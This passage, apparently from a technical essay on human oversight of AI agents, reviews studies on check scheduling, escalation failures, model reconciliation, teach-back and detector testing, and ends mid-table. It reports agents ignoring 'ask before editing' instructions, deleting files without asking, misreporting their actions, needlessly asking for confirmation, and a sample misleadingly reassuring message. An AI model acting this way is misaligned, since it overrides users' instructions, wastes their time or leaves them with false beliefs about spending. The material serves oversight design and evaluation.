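The pause rule covers one step at a time. In a long task, an early mistake can also spoil later steps, so the designer has to decide how far the agent should run between checks. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a scheduling problem and looks for the checks that minimise the total time to finish the task correctly.

The researchers first watched eight people use three commercial agents for five tasks, such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking the agent's work only at the end. The most common error was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. In one case, its list of actions showed a click on 4 July while the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

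When participants found something wrong, they usually followed the same pattern:

1. **Confirmation:** they compared the result with what they had wanted.
2. **Diagnosis:** they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error.
3. **Correction:** they told the agent how to fix it.
4. **Redo:** they waited while the agent repeated the work from that step onwards.

Participants reached diagnosis in 35 of 40 trials and correction in 33. In two trials they preferred to fix a small error in the file themselves.

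Zhou and colleagues built a model on this pattern. They assume that a result is clearly right or wrong, that users don't know the task well enough to skip steps when they look for an error, that an uncorrected error affects later steps, and that everything before a confirmed step is correct.

Let a be the chance that the agent gets a step right. Suppose the user last confirmed step i and the next check comes after step j. If every step takes equally long, the expected time to finish is

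T(i, j) = confirm + a^(j−i) × V(j) + Σ a^(m−i−1) × (1 − a) × [(m − i) × diagnose + correct + (j − m + 1) × redo + V(m − 1)].

The sum covers the cases in which at least one step up to the check is wrong, where m is the position of the first error and runs from i + 1 to j. The second term covers the case in which all of those steps are right. V(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end of the task. In the full model, each step can also have its own accuracy and times.

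Later checks mean fewer confirmations but more work to repeat after a mistake. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 2 of an eight-step shopping task in which each step takes 20 seconds. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to repeat seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the user checks after step 4, it has to repeat three, which takes 60 seconds. A program finds the best schedule by working backwards from the compulsory check at the end. For each step, it chooses the next check that gives the lowest expected remaining time.

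The schedule depends heavily on the agent's accuracy. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the model placed a check after nearly every step when accuracy was 70 per cent or lower. The number of checks fell quickly as accuracy rose above 80 per cent, and at 99 per cent only the final check remained. When some steps were less reliable than others, the checks clustered around those steps.

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task once with the model's schedule and once with a single check at the end. The schedule cut the average time by 13.5 per cent, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. It saved about 29 per cent on tasks with early errors and 2 per cent on those with errors in the middle, but tasks with late errors took 4.5 per cent longer. Thirty-nine participants preferred the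 schedule and seven preferred the single check.

These savings come from runs that contained an error. In a run without one, extra checks only add time, so the average saving would be smaller for a reliable agent. The model used accuracies of 87.5 to 93 per cent per step, at which only about a third of whole runs would succeed. Agents have improved since then, so applying the model today would lead to fewer checks for many tasks.

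But the model includes only lost time. Under it, a user would check a shopping agent that is 99 per cent accurate only once, at the end, after it had spent the money. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the calculation, and making checks compulsory before high-stakes actions. The model also assumes that users always recognise a wrong result when they check it, although participants in the first study failed to identify an error in five trials. It therefore makes sense to use their schedule when the agent can repeat the work, and the pause rule before steps that nobody can undo.

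### Fewer problems, but no better at catching them

Even if the agent pauses at the right time, the user still has to notice the problem. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 participants and agents working on live websites. They compared four oversight strategies that differed in how the user and the agent divided the work and how closely the user was involved.

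The choice of strategy affected how often people encountered a problematic action more reliably than it affected whether they corrected one. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but participants using those strategies did not improve as much at intervening when something did go wrong. Whether they intervened depended partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement, not just on which controls they had. No strategy scored best on every measure of how participants felt about it.

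Agreeing on a plan can reduce the number of harmful steps without much changing r in the pause rule. A company that only counts incidents could see the number fall and wrongly conclude that its users had become good at catching mistakes. It needs to measure separately how often problems arise and how often users correct the ones they see.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found a similar separation in a study of manipulative website designs, such as defaults that favour the seller. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised an agent. Some avoided a manipulation without identifying it. Several also said supervising narrowed their attention, which means they could easily have missed a problem elsewhere on the page.

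### Asking too rarely and asking too often

An agent can pause when it doesn't need to or fail to pause when it should. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent handled a task in a way its user did not expect. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, they report using a language model to find 6,623 such failures, which they sorted into 23 categories.

"Under-escalation" (276 reports) covers agents that take consequential or hard-to-reverse steps, such as deleting files, without asking. One user complained that GitHub Copilot does not stop and ask as a human developer would. "Over-escalation" (81 reports) covers agents that ask for confirmation when they should clearly have carried on. Another user said the agent strayed from its instructions so often that "babysitting" it took several times longer than doing the work alone.

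People are more likely to post about a deleted database than about an unnecessary question, so the counts don't show that asking too little is three times as common as asking too much. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, the failures that most of them had encountered were not the ones that appeared most often on Reddit.

The survey is more useful for comparing how serious the two errors are. Participants gave over-escalation an average severity of 1.93 out of 5, one of the lowest ratings, and placed under-escalation among the failures that are both serious and hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, but their view fits the example of the $200 ticket, where an unnecessary pause wastes $2 and a missing one can lose the whole price. The ratings also suggest that designers shouldn't tune an agent by complaints alone, because users see every unnecessary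 question but may not find out about a step the agent should have asked about.

Agents that ignored explicit instructions made up the second-largest category in the Reddit reports, with 863 cases. Mittal and colleagues give "ask before editing" as an example. An agent may therefore skip a pause that only its prompt requires. For high-stakes steps, the payment or file system should block the action until the user answers.

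### Which steps should trigger a pause

Pausing before every step is easy to build and needs no estimate of p, but it uses up the user's attention on steps where L is tiny. Pausing only before irreversible steps is a better default, because those steps usually have the largest losses. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation when a step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope of the task, and suggests that logging and a later check may be enough for low-risk browsing.

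However, steps that are reversible at first can become irreversible as they accumulate or as time passes. A user can easily undo one changed calendar entry, but not 300 after the invitations have gone out. If a free hold on a booking lapses, the user can lose the trip. The agent should therefore apply the rule to the combined effect of all steps since the user's last check, and reassess that effect when a deadline approaches.

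Designers can also reduce L so that the agent needs fewer pauses. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* recommends drafts, trial runs and recycle bins wherever the task allows them. If the agent moves old photographs to a folder that it empties after 30 days, the user can restore any that were moved by mistake in a few minutes. The agent can then wait until it is about to empty the folder and ask about all the files at once.

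### Stopping in a state that is safe to leave

When the agent pauses matters as much as whether it pauses. Suppose the user wants to move a trip from Friday to Saturday. If the agent cancels the Friday trip and then pauses to ask about the Saturday fare, the user may end up with no trip. The agent should ask about the fare before it cancels the Friday trip.

An agent can stop safely when no transaction is half finished and no background process will carry on without the user. An agent reorganising files should finish and verify the current copy before stopping, and leave the originals in place. *SecODD* includes a halted state in which the software suspends the agent and reduces its authority to a minimum. The travel agent could similarly suspend its standing permission to buy anything below $400 until the user replies, so that another part of the task can't use it in the meantime.

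The agent also has to pause before harm occurs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks after taking an irreversible action is only notifying the user. The paper also argues that people need real alternatives, including the ability to change the plan, withdraw the agent's access and restore a safe state.

### When the user does not answer

The agent should not treat silence as permission for an irreversible step. If it buys the ticket after ten minutes without a reply, the pause protects only users who reply within that time. With a 10 per cent chance of a timely answer and an 80 per cent chance that the answer helps, r falls to 0.08, and the benefit of pausing before the $200 purchase drops from $18 to $2.40.

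Waiting can also cost money. If leaving the ticket unbought overnight costs the user $20 on average because fares rise, c increases from $2 to $22. This exceeds the $18 benefit, so under the rule, the agent should buy immediately, provided the user has authorised the purchase. A free hold is better than either option because it removes most of the cost of waiting without spending the money. If no hold is available, the agent can ask at the start of the task what it should do if a fare is about to expire and it can't reach the user.

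The agent can usually do other work while it waits. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, the agent submits its question and keeps searching while the person is unavailable, as long as another search is worthwhile. If a search succeeds, the person no longer has to answer and the agent no longer has to wait. The travel agent could likewise compare hotels while it waits for an answer about the ticket, but it should not work on anything that depends on that answer.

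If the work can't wait for the user, someone else may be able to answer. Microsoft describes a prerelease feature in which a computer-using agent contacts a person named in its settings when it needs confirmation or more information. This helps only if that person knows enough about the task. A colleague could confirm a company's travel budget, for example, but probably wouldn't know which weekend the user wanted.

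### Using short waits

Users also have idle moments when an interruption is less disruptive than usual. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied the waits of up to a few minutes while an agent works. They interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors, but most found its trace hard to follow. Eleven said they switched to other work, and some then lost track of the task.

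The researchers built Sidecar, a chat panel that sits beside the agent and reads its work as it happens. Its "Decisions worth reviewing" list shows choices the agent made but the user never specified, such as the formula a party-planning app uses to calculate the number of dishes. The user can ask questions or ignore the list. Sidecar can't change the agent's work, so users can explore ideas without accidentally triggering an action.

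Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did one task with Sidecar and one without it, making either short videos or small web tools. A typical wait lasted just over a minute.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time spent in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the participant left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Median rating of progress made while waiting, out of 7 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
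| Median rating of mental demand, out of 7 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

With Sidecar, six participants discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One saw what kind of game it was building and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person understood what the agent was doing only when the finished screen appeared. An interruption like this is a good time to correct a false belief, because the user has already stopped working and the agent may not yet have done anything irreversible.

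The higher mental demand shows that using a wait still takes effort. Some participants felt that new suggestions arrived before they had dealt with the last ones, and a designer without a programming background had no use for details about an algorithm. Pu and colleagues did not test what participants understood, and five participants said that novelty was part of their interest. A short list of only the facts that could change the user's next decision would probably demand less. The agent still has to stop before it buys the ticket, because a user can ignore an optional panel or be away when the list appears.

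## Explaining again and checking that it worked

When an agent pauses because its user may have misunderstood, it needs a way to choose what to tell them and a way to check whether they have understood. Showing them the whole trace would make the one fact they are missing hard to find, and repeating a message they have already misread will probably fail again.

### The smallest set of corrections

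Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions, call this choice model reconciliation. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) introduced the idea. A robot picks the best plan according to its own model of the world, and a person judges that plan by a different model. For example, a robot called Fetch has to tuck in its arms and crouch before it moves. A person who doesn't know this will think the tucking is wasted effort. Telling them this fact makes the plan look sensible, and the robot can leave out everything else it knows.

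*Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) gives the condition in terms of cost. Let π be the agent's plan, U the user's model, and E a set of corrections taken from the agent's model. The explanation E is complete if

cost of π under (U + E) = lowest cost of any plan under (U + E).

After the corrections, the user would agree that the plan is optimal. A minimally complete explanation achieves this with the fewest corrections.

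In the travel example, the user writes "Book the Saturday one" without knowing that the agent has already bought the Friday trip. The agent's best plan for a single weekend in Lisbon is now to keep the Friday trip and buy nothing else. Suppose the user just wants the cheaper trip and assumes that tickets are refundable. The table shows the further cost the user would calculate for each plan.

| What the agent tells the user | Keep to the Friday trip | Take the Saturday trip | What the user prefers |
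|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $385 | $360 | Saturday |
| It has bought the Friday trip | $0 | −$25, after a refund | Saturday |
| The Friday fare is non-refundable | $385 | $360 | Saturday |
| Both facts | $0 | $360 | Friday |

The user needs both facts. A user who learns only about the purchase will ask the agent to cancel it and save $25. The two facts together are the minimally complete explanation, so the agent can leave out other differences between the models, such as the 24-hour limit on holds. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a later study with the same main title, also describes longer kinds of explanation. One covers every difference that concerns an action in the plan, and can include facts unrelated to the user's confusion.

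The shortest explanation also leaves out the standing permission to spend up to $400, because the user can judge this plan without knowing about it. They will need to know about it for their next decision, which may be whether to let the agent search again. A designer should therefore look for corrections that cover every decision the user is about to make. The agent may also be wrong about what the user wants. If the user can't leave before Saturday, buying a second trip may be the right choice, and the explanation has worked if they make that choice knowingly.

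A more serious problem is that model reconciliation changes the user's beliefs to match the agent's, which may be false. Davidov's agent wrongly believed that his family's photo folder was empty, and a perfect explanation of its plan would have convinced him of the same thing. *Order Matters* (2020) notes that an explanation can become an error report when it reveals that the robot's model was the wrong one. The agent should therefore base its corrections on receipts, files and settings, and let the user dispute them.

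### Working out what the user believes

The 2017 paper assumes that the robot already has the person's model, in the same formal language as its own. Nobody has such a model for a travel agent's user. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) replaces this assumption with a dialogue. In each round, the robot offers an explanation, the person responds, and the robot learns more about what the person believes from the response.

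A user's question can also reveal what they believe. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, describe a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. When a user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model compares the question with the robot's records in four steps:

1. Does the robot know this kind of object?
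2. Can it already do what the user wants?
3. Does it currently detect the object?
4. Is an unmet condition blocking the action, or has the robot never learned it?

The explanation comes from the first step that accounts for the disagreement. If the travel user asked "Why can't you switch me to Saturday?", a similar search would show that the agent has information about both trips but the fare conditions block an exchange. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) also uses model reconciliation when the user wants something that no plan can achieve.

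Besch and colleagues let the user correct the robot. If the robot won't open a drawer because its model lists the drawer as already open, the user can say that it is closed, and the robot updates its model. A travel-booking agent should check the user's correction against the booking before updating its model, because the user may be wrong.

This approach depends on the user asking a question, and a user who is confidently wrong won't ask one. The agent therefore still needs something to say to users whose beliefs it can't infer.

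### Reporting facts with their sources

*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) studies handovers, in which one worker passes an unfinished task to another. The sender often doesn't know who will take over or what that person knows, and can't ask them before writing the report. Bishop and colleagues therefore compare the available records with each other instead of trying to model the recipient.

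The system splits a computer log and the outgoing worker's written report into short facts. It labels each fact by whether both sources support it, only one does, or the two conflict. It then removes facts that later events have made outdated. For example, once the log shows that a patient has received a medicine, the system deletes the fact that the patient needs it. A language model writes the handover report from the remaining facts.

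For an AI agent that books travel, receipts and account records would serve as the log, and the agent's summary would take the place of the worker's report. If the summary lists the Friday trip as "held" but the receipt shows a payment, the system would flag the conflict before the user reads either.

Bishop and colleagues tested the system with 13 students, who spent ten minutes on a video game about caring for patients, with more tasks than they could finish and a two-minute interruption. The students then had five minutes to write a report for whoever took over. The researchers scored each report by how much searching it would save a successor and how much effort its false statements would waste. The total cost in the table is the searching still left to do plus three times the effort wasted by false statements. All figures are medians, and lower is better.

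| How the report was made | Cost of false statements | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| The player wrote it alone | 135.7 | 1,150.5 |
| A language model summarised the log and the player's report | 180.0 | 773.2 |
| The system reconciled both sources first | 45.7 | 370.2 |
| The system used only the log | 0 | 274.7 |

Reconciling the sources beforehand reduced the penalty for false statements to a quarter of what it was for the language model alone. The report based only on the log had the lowest total penalty, because players misremembered names and places and the system couldn't check anything the log had missed. But the players' reports also supplied facts that the log lacked, so the order could change if false statements counted for less, and the researchers chose the threefold weight themselves. This is a reason to rely on receipts for facts such as what an agent has spent, where a false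 statement can be costly.

These results come from GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old model. When Bishop and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Terra, the model did slightly better with the raw sources than with the reconciled ones (a total cost of 203 compared with 233) and produced no more misinformation. Current agents may therefore not need reconciled sources to write an accurate summary. Labelling sources could still help a user check the summary, although the reports in this study did not display the labels. Nobody used the reports to take over a task, so the scores describe what the reports contain, not what a reader would understand from them.

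The case against modelling the recipient is also weaker for agents. An agent can identify its user, often has a record of which messages they have opened, and can ask them questions. It can take its facts from the records and start with what has changed since the user last looked.

### A clearer trace and a more confident user

Accurate facts help only if users notice the ones that matter. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and shows its steps as text and screenshots. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only three of those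 six users noticed.

The researchers then redesigned the trace. The new version lists the task's requirements, each marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and then the agent's assumptions. Clicking an item takes the user to the evidence for it. Twelve other employees each judged eight finished answers, four with each design. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original trace | New design |
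|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants recognised wrong answers about 40 seconds faster with the new design, although a difference of that size could be due to chance in such a small study. They also made two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each design, so with the new one they accepted two more correct answers but caught no more errors. Those who missed an error were more certain with the new design that nothing was wrong.

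The green ticks may be partly responsible. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement still got a tick when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. The Cumulative Consent Ledger avoids this weakness by taking its statements from a separate monitor.

A plausible account of the agent's method can also mislead people. For example, a user can follow every step of a search for flights and still not know that the agent has paid for one. In an earlier test of three designs, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps looked reasonable. Participants correctly judged 39 per cent of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of those steps, and 65 per cent when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The designs were tested on different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

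### Summaries for a user who has been away

In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a display for people who do other work while an agent runs. A small window shows the agent's latest step and changes colour when several actions in a row have failed. When the user returns, the agent stays paused while a narrated replay highlights what it did on the screen.

Thirty participants did arithmetic while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers had told the agent to add two wrong scores to each column. The spreadsheets averaged 1.31 errors with Sidekick, compared with 2.51 with only a chat window and 2.32 with a chat window and a small window of text updates. Participants did not check the agent significantly more often or for longer with Sidekick, and they did no worse at the arithmetic.

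Some participants said the replay helped them resume. One used it to see what the agent had edited, and usually checked the cell the agent had just finished. But Chang and colleagues tested the replay only together with the coloured window and other cues, and 21 participants said the colours helped, so we can't tell from the study how much the summaries contributed. The researchers also counted errors in the spreadsheet but didn't test what participants believed about the agent's work.

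The text window's colour never changed, and one participant said that this "made it seem everything was fine". Any status display could have this fault. For example, a travel app that shows the same blue panel before and after a payment could give its user the same impression.

### What the agent can leave out

A short explanation takes less of the user's time, but it relies on them to supply the rest. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested how well people do this. Their assistant extends a standard model of how speakers choose their words, which scores a message *m* about a fact *f* as

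score = log Pr(the listener infers *f* from *m*) − cost of saying *m*.

A listener who already expects a fact can infer it from a few words. The travel user thinks the agent is waiting, so they are unlikely to infer from "Friday is sorted" that it has bought anything, and the longer message is worth the extra words.

In the experiment, 114 people watched 24 changing numbers for four drones and clicked on any that became critical. Before each scene, a briefing told them about either most or only a few of the coming problems. One group heard every alert in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", until the assistant ran out of speaking time. For the other group, the assistant shortened this to "battery low" when the briefing made the rest predictable, and used the time saved to mention other problems.

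People with the adaptive assistant caught 85.8 per cent of the problems, compared with 78.5 per cent in the other group. The difference was largest when the briefing had covered little (86.0 against 74.5 per cent). After a shortened alert, they found a problem that fit the alert 95.3 per cent of the time, almost as often as after a full alert (97.9 per cent).

The result depends on two conditions that rarely hold for an agent: the assistant knew exactly what each briefing had contained, and it chose which problems to mention and when. An agent has to guess what its user remembers. Because the assistant made those choices, the shorter wording may not have caused the improvement. People acted better during the scene, but their beliefs about it afterwards were no more accurate. That matters more for someone who has to remember next week that they have a trip booked than for a drone operator.

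Das and colleagues tested whether an alert has to name the problem in full, but not whether it has to state the consequences, such as that booking the Saturday trip would leave the user with two trips. Until someone tests this, an agent should state the consequence whenever a wrong guess would be expensive.

Leaving out finished or irrelevant steps seems safer. In Bishop and colleagues' study, reports that covered only the outstanding work and what a successor needed for it saved about as much searching as far longer reports that listed everything. Evidence from medicine is less clear. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) found that simplified or redesigned consent forms improved understanding in 9 of 22 comparisons, and it leaves open whether short forms work better than long ones. Cutting words is useful when it makes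 the important fact easier to find, but removing that fact does harm.

### Teach-back, step by step

Even after a good explanation, the agent has to check that the user understood. Asking "Is that clear?" is a poor check, because people misjudge their own understanding. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a study of patients in Romania, found that how well patients thought they understood consent did not match how well they did on a test. It recommends teach-back, in which a person restates in their own words what they have heard.

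Seely, Higgs and Nigh (2022), in *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, describe a version for surgeons:

1. The doctor explains something new.
2. The doctor makes a framing statement, such as "I want to make sure I explained correctly."
3. The patient says in their own words what they have understood.
4. The doctor corrects whatever is missing or wrong, in terms that suit this patient.
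5. The doctor asks again, and repeats the cycle until the patient can explain it.

The framing statement presents the exercise as a check on the explanation, so that the patient doesn't feel tested. *The "teach-back" method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, which reports a simulation with 34 patients, gives the same advice.

Unlike a multiple-choice probe, teach-back can reveal a false belief that the designer never thought of. An agent can use a language model to judge the user's answer, provided that the model checks the answer against the booking record and a designer has decided beforehand which facts an adequate answer must contain.

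Doctors often skip teach-back even when they believe they use it. Seely and colleagues cite a study in which medical residents thought they used it to confirm understanding 60 per cent of the time, but did so only 2.5 per cent of the time. After training, the actual rate rose to 53 per cent. Software can at least perform the step every time a designer requires it.

### Whether teach-back improves understanding

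The most encouraging results come from *Interventions to Improve Patient Comprehension in Informed Consent* (Glaser, Nouri and colleagues, 2020), a review of 52 studies of 60 ways to help patients understand a treatment before agreeing to it. The table shows how many of each kind produced a statistically significant improvement over ordinary consent.

| Kind of intervention | Significant improvement |
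|---|---|
| Written material | 6 of 14 |
| Audio or video | 15 of 27 |
| Several components together | 2 of 3 |
| Interactive digital material | 11 of 13 |
| Discussion with teach-back, or with a test and feedback | 3 of 3 |

Three studies are very few, and Glaser and colleagues judged 23 of the 52 studies to have a high risk of bias. Nishimura and colleagues found less favourable results in their review of randomised trials of consent, mostly for medical research. Only one of three interventions with a test and feedback significantly improved understanding. Extended discussion helped in three of six.

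Counting significant results makes the two reviews look further apart than they are. In the two trials that Nishimura and colleagues count as failures, average scores rose from 57 to 68 per cent and from 57 to 67 per cent, but the trials had only 24 and 32 participants. One of the successes in Glaser and colleagues' review, a trial by Fink and colleagues at several hospitals, raised the average only from 68.2 to 71.4 per cent. This smaller gain was presumably significant because the trial had more patients. According to Seely and colleagues, another of the three successes was a follow-up to Fink's trial and mainly found that patients were satisfied, so the three successes out of three provide little independent evidence.

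Some of the gains may also come from practising the test. The successful trial in Nishimura and colleagues' review involved 100 elderly volunteers. In one group, anyone who got a question wrong took the same quiz again, up to three times. That group averaged 89 per cent, compared with 69 per cent in the other group. A person can raise their score this way by remembering which answer was wrong, without understanding why. In the remaining study in Glaser and colleagues' review, spinal surgery patients took a 27-item true-or-false test, received corrections and discussed them with a nurse by telephone. They did better than other patients on later knowledge tests, even six months after the operation. They had probably forgotten particular answers by then, but the training still resembled the test.

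What people do afterwards would be better evidence, but the results on that are mixed. Seely and colleagues describe two studies of heart-failure patients in which teach-back improved knowledge but was not linked to fewer returns to hospital. They also cite a review that found 45 per cent fewer readmissions within 30 days when staff used teach-back at discharge, though its few trials were prone to selection bias.

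The agent should avoid questions that the user can answer by repeating its explanation. If it writes "You own a non-refundable Friday trip" and then asks what the user owns, a correct reply shows only that they read the sentence. Asking what would happen if they booked another trip requires them to use the fact. If they get it wrong, the second question should test the same fact in a different way.

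### A script for the Lisbon booking

The script below starts when the user writes "Book the Saturday one" without knowing about the Friday purchase. Before replying, the agent suspends its standing permission to buy trips and places a free hold on the Saturday trip, so the user can take their time.

| Part | What the agent writes | Where the content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | "I haven't booked the Saturday trip yet, because I bought the Friday one this morning for $385. Your permission for purchases under $400 allowed me to do that without asking." | The receipt and the payment settings |
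| What it means | "You already have a paid trip for this weekend." | The booking record, compared with the user's original request |
| What can be undone | "The Friday trip can't be refunded or exchanged. The Saturday trip is on a free hold until 10.30 tomorrow, and I've switched off my permission to buy." | The fare conditions, the hold and the settings |
| One question | "I want to check that I've explained this properly. If I book the Saturday trip now, what will you end up with?" | The answer must include both trips |
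| Correction, if the user answers "The Saturday trip" | "I should have been clearer. The Friday trip stays yours, so you'd have both. If you then travelled only on Saturday, what would happen to the $385?" | The answer must be that the money is lost |
| Condition for resuming | "I'll buy the Saturday trip only if you tell me you want both. Otherwise I'll let the hold lapse, and you'll pay nothing more." | The payment system blocks the purchase until then |

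The purchase and the non-refundable fare make up the minimally complete explanation from the start of this section, and the permission is included because it bears on the next decision. The script leaves out how the agent searched and why it preferred the Friday trip, although the user can ask. It also holds back the fact that a second booking would leave the user with two trips until they have had a chance to work this out, because otherwise they could simply repeat it.

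If the user replies "Both, and that's fine, my sister is coming", they have answered the question and met the condition, so the agent should book the trip without asking anything else. If the user says they cancelled the Friday trip by phone, the agent should check the booking again, since its record may be out of date. If the second answer is also wrong, a third question in the same style will probably annoy the user more than it helps. The agent could instead show both trips on a calendar, with the amount paid beside each, and hold off on buying the Saturday trip.

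The exchange takes longer than a simple approval prompt. If it takes $5 worth of the user's time and attention and prevents the mistake 60 per cent of the time, it is worth doing under the pause rule for a $360 ticket whenever the chance of a misunderstanding is above 2.3 per cent. For a free hold or an editable draft, one line in the next update is enough.

### How a reassuring explanation can go wrong

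An agent could also respond to the same instruction like this:

"Good news! I compared 14 options with your calendar and budget and secured the Friday trip. It's on the right weekend, under $400, and within the permission you gave me. I can book the Saturday one now. Does that all make sense?"

Every statement in this message is true, but "secured" could mean either a free hold or a purchase, and none of the ticked items is about refunds. The account of the search makes the agent look careful, an impression that led some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study to accept wrong answers. The closing question encourages the user to say yes without having to work anything out.

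Suppose the user had started to wonder whether the agent was still waiting. After reading this explanation, they conclude that it has put a hold on the Friday trip as a precaution and will drop it when they choose Saturday. They reply "Yes, perfect", with more confidence than before, and the agent spends another $360. A badly chosen teach-back question would not have revealed the misunderstanding. If the agent had asked which trip it had secured, the user would have answered "The Friday one", and the log would contain a full explanation, a correct answer and a clear approval for a purchase they did not want.

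## Testing a detector and the agent's response

An agent that gave the reassuring explanation of the Friday trip would pass a careless test. To catch the failure, testers need evidence of the user's beliefs from a source other than the agent. They also need to know whether the detector missed the user's misunderstanding, the agent carried on despite a warning, or the agent paused but explained the wrong fact.

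### Planting a divergence, with matched controls

In a planted divergence, testers deliberately make the agent do something different from what the user probably believes it is doing, so they know what the detector should find. Anthropic ran a test of this kind with a dangerous command in Claude Code, but it recorded only what people clicked.

Testers could prepare three versions of one segment of the travel agent's task on a simulated booking site, where nobody spends real money. The segment starts with the search and ends just before the agent acts on the user's next instruction.

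| Version | What the agent does | What the screen shows | What most users will believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted divergence | Buys the Friday trip | "Friday trip sorted", above both options | The agent is waiting (false) |
| No purchase | Waits | "Friday trip found", above both options | The agent is waiting (true) |
| Announced purchase | Buys the Friday trip | "I've bought the Friday trip for $385. It's non-refundable." | The agent has bought it (true) |

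A detector that reacts to spending instead of false beliefs will flag the announced purchase as often as the hidden one. The version without a purchase shows how often the detector flags people who are just slow to choose. All three versions should have the same prices and number of steps, and testers should assign them at random. Each person should encounter a hidden purchase only once, because someone who has discovered one will look for another.

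A planted divergence doesn't always produce a comprehension gap. Some users will guess what "sorted" means, and a few will misread even the plain announcement, so testers should label each segment by what the user actually believed. They freeze the task at the end of the segment, as in SAGAT, and ask about the status of the Friday trip. Before that question, the detector must record its output and the time, using a threshold fixed in advance. It must never receive the answer. Testers should count "Not sure" separately from wrong answers.

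The question may itself prompt the user to look for a receipt, so testers can't use the same segment to tell whether the agent's explanation would have worked. They need a separate experiment in which they decide at random how the agent responds and question the user only afterwards.

### Detection measures for 200 segments

Suppose the questions reveal a gap in 40 of 200 segments. The detector flags 30 of those 40 and 32 of the other 160.

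| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User has a gap | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| User has no gap | 32 | 128 | 160 |

These counts give four measures:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of gaps that the detector finds: 30 / 40 = 75 per cent.
- **The false-alarm rate** is the share of segments without a gap that it flags: 32 / 160 = 20 per cent.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that are right: 30 / 62 = 48 per cent.
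- **d-prime** measures how well the detector separates the two groups, whatever its threshold: z(0.75) − z(0.20) = 0.67 + 0.84 ≈ 1.5.

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0. A detector that flags both groups equally often has a d-prime of 0.

Sensitivity alone is a poor measure of a detector, because a detector that flags everybody reaches 100 per cent. Moving the threshold changes both sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, but it does not change d-prime if the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width in both groups. If a stricter threshold cut the false-alarm rate to 5 per cent, this detector would find about 45 per cent of the gaps.

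Delay is the time from the start of the gap to the flag. If the agent buys the Friday trip at 10.00 and the detector flags the gap at 10.04, the delay is four minutes. That is soon enough if the user writes "Book the Saturday one" at 10.06, but too late if they write it at 10.03 and the agent obeys at once. Testers should therefore also report how many gaps the detector finds before the next irreversible step. If it flagged 30 of 40 gaps, but only 24 of them in time, its useful sensitivity is 24 / 40, or 60 per cent. An average delay leaves out the ten missed gaps, which have no delay to measure, so it makes the detector look faster than it is.

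Forty gaps are also too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. Even if every segment came from a different person, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 60 to 86 per cent.

### How rare gaps change the value of a flag

Testers plant gaps often so that they have enough to count. In ordinary use, perhaps only 5 per cent of segments contain one. In 1,000 such segments, the same detector would find 37.5 of the 50 gaps on average and raise 190 false alarms. Precision would fall from 48 per cent to 37.5 / 227.5, or about 16 per cent.

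Five out of six flags would then be false, but the agent may still be right to pause, depending on what is at stake. The next table shows the expected cost of 1,000 steps, including the losses that a pause fails to prevent. As in the earlier examples of the pause rule, an interruption costs $2, and pausing prevents the loss in 60 per cent of cases where there is a gap.

| When the agent pauses | Non-refundable ticket ($200 loss), gaps in 5% | Refundable ticket ($20 loss), gaps in 5% | Refundable ticket ($20 loss), gaps in 20% |
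|---|---|---|---|
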